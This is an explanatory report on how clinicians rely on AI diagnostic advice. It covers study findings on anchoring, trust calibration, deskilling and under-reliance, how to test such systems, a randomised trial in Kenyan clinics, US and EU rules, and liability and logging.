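The obvious defence against anchoring is to have the clinician record a diagnosis before she sees the system's. Researchers call this order human-first and the reverse AI-first. Xu and colleagues tested both in their dermatology experiments. People in the AI-first groups saw the advice with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Among the primary care physicians who got written reasons from a language model, the share who were fully deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher with AI-first than with human-first, the largest increase for any format. This evidence for human-first is less clear than Xu and colleagues take it to be, because each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is about four people. As noted earlier, the measure also counts as deferential some physicians who simply knew little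 dermatology.

Final accuracy did not differ by order. The estimated difference among physicians was two points, with a confidence interval extending to nine points in one direction and five in the other. Physicians and lay people both gave significantly more accurate first answers with AI-first, because they already had advice that was usually right. Xu and colleagues also report that AI-first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong.

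Everett and colleagues' trial slightly favours showing physicians the AI's assessment before they give their own. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Whether the AI or the physician went first, the system could then show a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

| | Average score | Gain over usual resources (95% confidence interval) |
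|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% | – |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. The baseline in the first row comes from the clinicians who answered before the AI did, so some of their later gain could come from a second look at the case.

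AI-first had two advantages in this trial that it would not have everywhere. The AI alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so a clinician who anchored on its answer usually anchored on a good one. The clinician-first group also got less independent advice, because the AI had read their answers. It was instructed to disregard them but didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first.

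In Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the model never saw the clinician's answer, asking for that answer before showing the model's advice did not measurably reduce accuracy. It also produces the record of first judgements that a hospital needs to measure reliance. It therefore seems a sensible default for clinicians who can form their own opinion. A clinician who has no idea what is causing a rash gains little from typing a guess, and could see the advice straight away.

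Gaube and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which the system gives advice only when the clinician asks. People often discount advice they have chosen to receive, so this might reduce over-reliance. But physicians in the planted-error trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and the errors still misled them. Clinicians also tend to ask when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to judge the reply.

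### Asking clinicians how far to trust the advice

Trust calibration means adjusting one's trust in a system to match its reliability. The simplest way to encourage it is to ask clinicians whether they think the AI is right. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 case histories each, with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses for every case. The list included the correct diagnosis in exactly half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

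Physicians who had to answer the question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not significant, and the confidence interval runs from about 13 points worse with the question to 4 points better. So few physicians took part that a small benefit remains possible.

Their answers suggest why it failed:

| | Diagnosis was on the list | Diagnosis was not on the list |
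|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was not | 13 | 36 |

The physicians trusted 87 of 100 good lists and 64 of 100 bad ones, so their trust was only weak evidence that a list was good (likelihood ratio 0.87 / 0.64 = 1.36). They made the right diagnosis more often when they judged the list correctly than when they misjudged it (54.5% against 20.8%). This doesn't show that judging lists correctly improves diagnosis, because a physician who recognises appendicitis can both name it and see that it is on the list.

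Asking the question may even have raised physicians' trust in the AI. Afterwards, those who had answered it estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% among the others, although this difference was not significant either. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that nothing on the screen helped physicians notice when they were trusting the AI too much. The traffic light in the later trial provided such information, which may be why it worked when the question alone had not.

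Other research on showing users an AI's confidence and explanations is mixed. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on the subject. In 38, this information improved understanding and accuracy, and in 22, some formats added mental effort or led users to rely too much on the AI (some studies found both). Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied on self-reports, which are a poor guide to what people do, as Gaube and colleagues' study of radiologists shows.

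The clinician's own doubt may be a better signal. Participants in Gaube and colleagues' experiment felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, even though they had often followed the advice. A system could ask the clinician how sure she is before she signs, and send the film to a radiologist if she accepts the system's label but reports low confidence.

### Slowing acceptance or slowing overruling

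Friction is extra effort the clinician must make to complete an action, such as another click or a typed reason. A designer can add it to accepting the label or to overruling it, with opposite effects.

Many systems make it harder to overrule a classification than to accept it. The physician can accept "pneumonia" with one click, but to reject it she has to choose a reason from a menu and confirm. Near the end of a shift, she may accept a label she half doubts because that is quicker. The log will then show high agreement, which a manager may mistake for a sign that the system is good.

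Cenacchi and colleagues ran 480,000 simulations, based on 276 recorded interviews, of psychologists responding to an AI's estimates of depression and trauma. A confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. No real psychologist took part, and the rise follows partly from a rule in the program that turns an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated inclination to override falls below a friction threshold. The 23% therefore does not measure how strongly real clinicians would react. The rule also applies whether the AI's estimate is right or wrong.

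Slowing some overrides can still make sense. Cenacchi and colleagues cite research in which doctors made fewer inappropriate prescriptions when they had to justify an exception. Requiring a justification suits a warning about a known allergy, which rests on firm evidence and which few doctors have good reason to ignore. A classifier's diagnosis should be easier to override, and doctors who face too many interruptions learn to dismiss them unread.

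Requiring the physician to answer a question before she accepts the system's classification is meant to make her check it, but it takes time. In the 100-film example, she ends up agreeing with the system on 97 films, so a 20-second question each time would take 32 minutes. If the question appears only when she gives up her own first diagnosis, she answers it on 12 films, which takes four minutes. This covers every film on which the system could persuade her to abandon a right answer, but not the two films on which she and the system make the same mistake.

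The wording of the question probably matters. A doctor may simply click through "Are you sure?" "Which finding supports pneumonia?" makes her look at the film again, but she can answer it with a greyish area that she found because she was looking for it. "Which finding doesn't fit pneumonia?" might be better, since it makes her look for evidence against the label. Sakamoto and colleagues' null result is a reason to test even a well-worded question before requiring every doctor to answer it.

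### Training and feedback

A course can teach clinicians that AI makes convincing mistakes, which many of them don't know, but it can't give them the skill to recognise a particular one. The physician who missed the collapsed lung, for example, could pass an exam on automation bias and still miss it again. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

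Training on the system's actual errors seems more promising. Gaube and colleagues propose that clinicians practise before they start using a system, on cases selected to show where it does well and badly. If an X-ray model often misses disease behind the heart, a clinician could read twenty such films with its advice and see the right answer after each one. Gaube and colleagues regard the best form of this training as an open question. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a related pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then practised with a chatbot built into a web application.

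Unstructured practice may mainly make people like the system. After an hour with Everett and colleagues' tool, 99% of the clinicians were open to using AI for complex reasoning, up from 91%. About 96% said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, but that does not measure whether they would notice a bad recommendation.

Once a system is in use, a department could use its log to send each physician the films on which she gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, along with those on which she rejected good advice. Seeing both should make her less likely to become more suspicious of everything the system suggests. The feedback should show her the film again, because it will often arrive weeks later, when a biopsy or a second scan settles the diagnosis.

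### Loss of skill

All of these measures depend on a clinician who can still do the task without AI. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared the two periods without random assignment, so other changes over time could explain some of the fall.

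Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

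| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Pedersen and colleagues explain the contrast by timing. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted examinations during a period when the same doctors used AI for others, so any loss of skill may fade once the doctors stop using AI. The loss would still matter to a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because its doctors would have to work unassisted whenever the network failed.

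Other explanations are possible. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The less experienced ones were still learning, and 17 months of practice could have hidden a loss. The study was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found.

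Spotting a polyp is also different from weighing an argument about heart failure, and these studies can't show whether clinicians who read a machine's reasons every day get worse at coming up with their own. A hospital can check by regularly having clinicians diagnose some cases without AI and comparing the results with those from before it introduced the system. These cases would also give the clinicians practice.

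### The cost of relying too little

Clinicians also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores on written cases. According to Sánchez, physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In the later trial of trained physicians in Pakistan, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Written cases make a model look better because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down, but the physicians still left a lot of good advice unused.

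Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies of algorithm aversion find it, even when people know the algorithm is more accurate, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Better design may reduce the loss. Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 trial, but their system compared the clinician's reasoning with its own, and scores rose by 7 to 10 points. They attribute the gain to the design, although their participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

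A countermeasure that makes clinicians more cautious about all advice can therefore do harm. In the 100-film example, the physician switched to the system's answer 12 times, 8 of them correctly and 4 wrongly, and ended with 92 correct diagnoses. If a warning halved both numbers, she would make 4 good switches and 2 bad ones and end with 90. That warning would be worthwhile only if an error caused by the system counted more than twice as much as one it prevented. If a warning instead helped her recognize when the system was right, and she made 7 good switches and 1 bad one, she would end with 94.

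## Testing the system and assigning responsibility

The developer has to measure how a warning or an argument affects the physician's diagnoses, first on recorded cases, where wrong advice can't hurt anyone, and then in real care. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether the physician will get 90 diagnoses right or 94.

### A test on recorded cases

The cases need confirmed diagnoses, and the participants should be the kind of clinicians who will use the system. The developer then makes four measurements on the same cases:

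1. Clinicians work alone. They answer, reconsider and answer again, so that the benefit of a second look doesn't later pass for a benefit of the AI.
2. The AI works alone.
3. Clinicians answer, see the AI's label and confidence score, and answer again.
4. Clinicians do the same, but the label and score come with the argument.

If clinicians are randomly assigned to receive the argument or not, and the labels are identical, any difference between the last two results that is larger than chance would explain is the effect of the argument.

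Some of the advice in the test must be wrong, at a rate the developer knows. The planted-error trials in Pakistan used wrong advice in three of six cases. The system's own mistakes make better test material than invented ones, which may be easier to spot, but collecting real mistakes takes work. If the system is right 95% of the time, finding six mistakes takes about 120 confirmed cases.

For every case, the developer records both answers, the time taken and the clinician's confidence. Confidence matters because an unsure clinician can still ask for help. Doctors then rate how much harm each answer could have done, without knowing which group it came from.

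Here are invented results for 12 chest X-rays, with the AI right on 10:

| | AI right (10 films) | AI wrong (2 films) | All 12 films | Seconds per film | Serious errors per 100 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 70% | 60% | 68.3% | 60 | 6 |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 83.3% | – | 8 |
| Clinicians with label | 80% | 50% | 75.0% | 55 | 5 |
| Clinicians with label and argument | 86% | 35% | 77.5% | 75 | 7 |

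A developer who published only the "all films" column could report that the argument improved accuracy by 2.5 points, without disclosing that it also cut accuracy on the wrongly labelled films by 15 points, took 20 seconds longer and led to more serious errors.

The average also depends on how many errors the developer chose to include. If the AI had been wrong on six of the 12 films and the clinicians had responded the same way, they would have scored 65% with the label and 60.5% with the argument. With these numbers, the argument improves average accuracy only if the AI is right more than 71% of the time. The developer should therefore report the first two columns separately, then use the earlier net-effect formula to combine them at the error rate the hospital expects.

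A 12-film test with two wrong labels reveals almost nothing about one clinician, who can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on those two films, and not much about a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the score from 50% to 35%, the developer needs about 170 answers to wrong advice in each group. That takes 85 clinicians per group if each sees two wrong labels, or about 28 if each sees six. Detecting a fall of five percentage points takes about 1,560 answers per group, or 780 clinicians if each sees two wrong labels.

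Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every answer as independent. If everyone sees the same two mistakes and one is unusually hard to spot, recruiting more clinicians won't correct for that. It is better to collect more mistakes and show different ones to different people.

Before clinicians use the system on patients, the hospital can run it silently on current cases and compare its output with what the patients turn out to have. The comparison gives a local error rate to put into the formula. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists this "shadow deployment" among the methods the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for medical devices that use generative AI.

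### Whether such a test measures the right thing

Venkatesh Sivaraman, who led the sepsis study in which clinicians negotiated with the AI, has since criticised tests of this kind, his own included. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task are poor stand-ins for clinical benefit. They give four reasons:

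- **Reliance is not a yes-or-no decision.** A clinician may follow only part of the advice, or get an idea from a recommendation she rejects.
- **The AI may have a different role in practice.** In a study, she sees the advice just before she decides. In a hospital, it may arrive after she has entered her orders, when it is useless.
- **The AI's task is only part of her job.** A wrong diagnosis "misleads" her in a study, but on the ward it might prompt her to order a test that reveals the truth.
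- **The benefit may lie elsewhere.** She might use an explanation to talk to the patient or to justify her decision to a colleague.

Their third reason is the most serious objection to the test above. If the emergency physician wrongly accepts "pneumonia" but also orders the BNP test, she scores zero on that case, although the result might have led her to correct the diagnosis within hours. She would score full marks for a right diagnosis even if she then gave the wrong treatment.

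Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep these measures. They also recommend letting clinicians write a diagnosis in their own words, measuring what the clinicians do next, and simulating conversations with patients and colleagues. They warn against assuming that a result for an AI in one role, such as an alert, will hold for another, such as a second opinion.

A good defense of testing on recorded cases is that no one can ethically give a doctor advice they know to be false about a real patient. In real care, the only wrong advice comes from the system's own mistakes, which are rare if the system is good and sometimes never discovered. A trial on patients can show whether the system helps them, but it will usually contain too few errors to show whether clinicians resist wrong advice.

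Testing with actors as patients can address part of the criticism. The developer can plant a wrong label, have the physician examine an actor, and let her order tests, phone a colleague and change her mind. The developer then scores the care the patient would have received. This costs far more per case than a test using X-rays, so it suits the few errors that worry the developer most.

### A trial on patients

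*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first large randomised trials of an LLM in routine care. The trial included 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. About half of those in the trial had AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. It read the record as the officer filled it in and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked. The officer was free to ignore the advice.

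Penda Health, which runs the clinics, had already worked with OpenAI to try the tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. According to Agweyu and colleagues, an almost identical tool led to fuller notes and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The new trial tested whether patients did better.

Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days:

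| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is not a significant difference. The raw failure rate was higher with AI, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients with AI and 24 without, while another supplied 90 with AI and 585 without. The difference in the raw totals therefore partly reflects differences between clinics, much as the vasopressor totals reflected differences between mild and severe cases.

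The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A benefit of that size would be worth having from a tool that cost four US cents per patient, but the trial was too small to confirm it. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 10,800 patients per group to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more than that because patients of the same officer resemble one another. For rare events such as deaths, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 patients are needed.

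The experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Some of the difference may reflect better notes rather than better care, since the experts were judging from the officers' notes. The trial found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

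A separate review covered 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. The experts rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Because they had rated the advice neutral or worse in only 82 cases, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice they had rated safe and appropriate. Under-reliance was probably the main fault, as it was among the primary care physicians Xu and colleagues studied.

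Forty-two bad alerts are too few to measure over-reliance well. If the experts had found that officers followed half of them, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of equal safety. Because the trial compared the tool with no tool, it can't show whether giving reasons helped.

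### The rules in the United States

US law treats diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on them. It is not binding, but it shows how the agency intends to read the law. In the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software escapes device regulation if it:

1. does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
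2. works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines;
3. supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it;
4. lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

An X-ray classifier fails the first condition even if it argues well. A system that instead reads the radiologist's written report and the patient's record could qualify, depending on the form of its answer. A ranked list of options meets the third condition. A single specific diagnosis normally doesn't, although the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA gives the example of a system that names one diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable". The man with the cough has a 20% chance of heart failure, which isn't highly improbable, so a system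 that argued only for pneumonia would have trouble fitting this exception.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling the professional which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how the developer built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in this patient's data. The agency also assumes she needs time to review all this. Advice on urgent decisions fails the condition, because automation bias gets worse when there is no time to consider anything else, and this would exclude advice on the man's sepsis. The cutoff for urgency is uncertain. Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are "time critical". The National Law Review adds that the term could cover many health care settings.

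The fourth condition gives developers a reason to add explanations, but not necessarily good ones. It doesn't require them to show that physicians who read the explanation reject wrong advice more often, though the FDA says some developers may need to test usability. An argument that a language model writes after another model has chosen the label isn't the basis for the recommendation, so on a natural reading it shouldn't satisfy the condition by itself. A developer could still present it as the basis, and a physician who checked every fact in it wouldn't notice that it was written afterward.

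Rules written for generative AI are further off. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no policy. Lenz describes a scheme that would grade risk by what the system does, from offering information to acting alone, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. A system that argues for a treatment would presumably count as "action directing", one step above the lowest level. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. After its release, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

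### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. This covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, whose manufacturers will have to satisfy the AI Act as well as the existing device rules.

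Under the text published by the European Commission, Article 14 on human oversight requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is not enough to ensure that overseers catch errors, as the planted-error trials with trained physicians showed. A provider who wants Article 14 to protect patients would also have to test whether overseers catch them.

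In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties:

| Type of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The second date applies to the pneumonia classifier. If its maker puts it on the market before then and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards, it is exempt from the high-risk duties, unless it is intended for public authorities. In that case, it must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules may change again before these deadlines. The European Commission can now limit duties that repeat those in the device rules, and Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

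As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* sets out, the Act gives a right to an explanation to people whom a decision affects significantly and, in their view, adversely. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which excludes ordinary diagnostic devices but includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Such software may also be a medical device, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

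The postponement did not change Article 86, so the article still seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, the rules that make an Annex III system high-risk don't start until December 2027, and it is unclear what a patient could demand before then.

Neither US nor EU rules require a classifier to argue for each label. US rules favor software whose basis a professional can review, and EU rules require output that a professional can interpret. A developer who adds a persuasive argument is making a design choice and can't defend it as a legal requirement.

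### Who answers for harm

Suppose the physician follows the argument for pneumonia, but the man has heart failure and dies. His family could blame her, the hospital that installed the system or the company that built it. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) note that a doctor may be fully liable for harm when her own hospital made the system and she made the final decision. They add that lawyers may be unable to examine a proprietary system, or to understand the data if they can. The doctor's actions are easier to reconstruct, which makes it easier to hold her responsible.

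Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 US adults, serving as mock jurors, a story in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual treatment and providing standard care instead gave no similar protection.

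Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. In the brain bleed case, telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect.

If real jurors think the same way, a doctor who overrules a correct AI takes a legal risk that she wouldn't face without the AI. That gives her a reason to accept labels she doubts or to order extra tests. Mansi and colleagues report that fear of lawsuits already leads doctors to order more tests and procedures, apparently without improving care.

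A written argument in the record probably matters more in a lawsuit than a bare classification, whether the clinician overrules it or follows it. If she overrules "pneumonia, 0.87", a lawyer can say that she ignored a number, but if the system also gave three sentences about a fever and a one-sided patch, the lawyer can read them aloud and ask her to answer each one. If she follows an argument that turns out to be wrong, it helps to explain why her decision seemed reasonable at the time, but it also lists claims that she could have checked. These are inferences, since the mock jurors judged responses to a recommendation or an alert, not to an argument.

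The kind of argument would matter too. A one-sided case for pneumonia would leave out the skipped tablets and make heart failure look like a reckless guess. If the record also included the evidence against pneumonia, it would show that she had a choice to make, and one sentence in her own words would explain her decision. Mansi and colleagues suggest helping doctors understand which information from an AI system could later serve as evidence.

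It would be fair to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the error. The developer knows how often the system is wrong and whether the reasons it gives are the ones it actually used. The hospital decides which patients the system is used on, whether the clinician gives her own classification before seeing the system's, and how much time she has. The clinician can answer for findings she could have checked at the bedside. It makes little sense to blame her for missing an error that nothing on the screen or in the patient could have revealed, even though she had the final say.

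### What to log

Taylor Wessing lists logging and monitoring after sale among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Measuring reliance already requires the clinician's first and final diagnoses and the confirmed one. A log that could also settle a dispute would add, for each case:

- the version of the model and its instructions;
- the information it received, and anything that was missing;
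- the label, the confidence score and the exact text of the argument, because a language model may word it differently next time;
- when the clinician opened the advice, and her confidence before and after;
- any objection she made, the system's reply, and her reason if she overruled it;
- any harm to the patient, once it is known.

Such a log can be used against clinicians. The experts in Kenya considered 716 of 1,000 responses to red alerts unjustified, and a lawyer with similar records could hire an expert to say the same. Clinicians who expect that may type whatever initial diagnosis looks safest, which would make the log useless for measuring reliance. Before logging starts, a hospital should decide who may read the entries and for what purpose, and tell its staff.

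The version number matters because the test results apply only to the version tested. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for their time, tied to a GPT-4o release from May 2025. When the supplier replaces the model, the hospital should at least repeat the test on recorded cases, using mistakes made by the new version.
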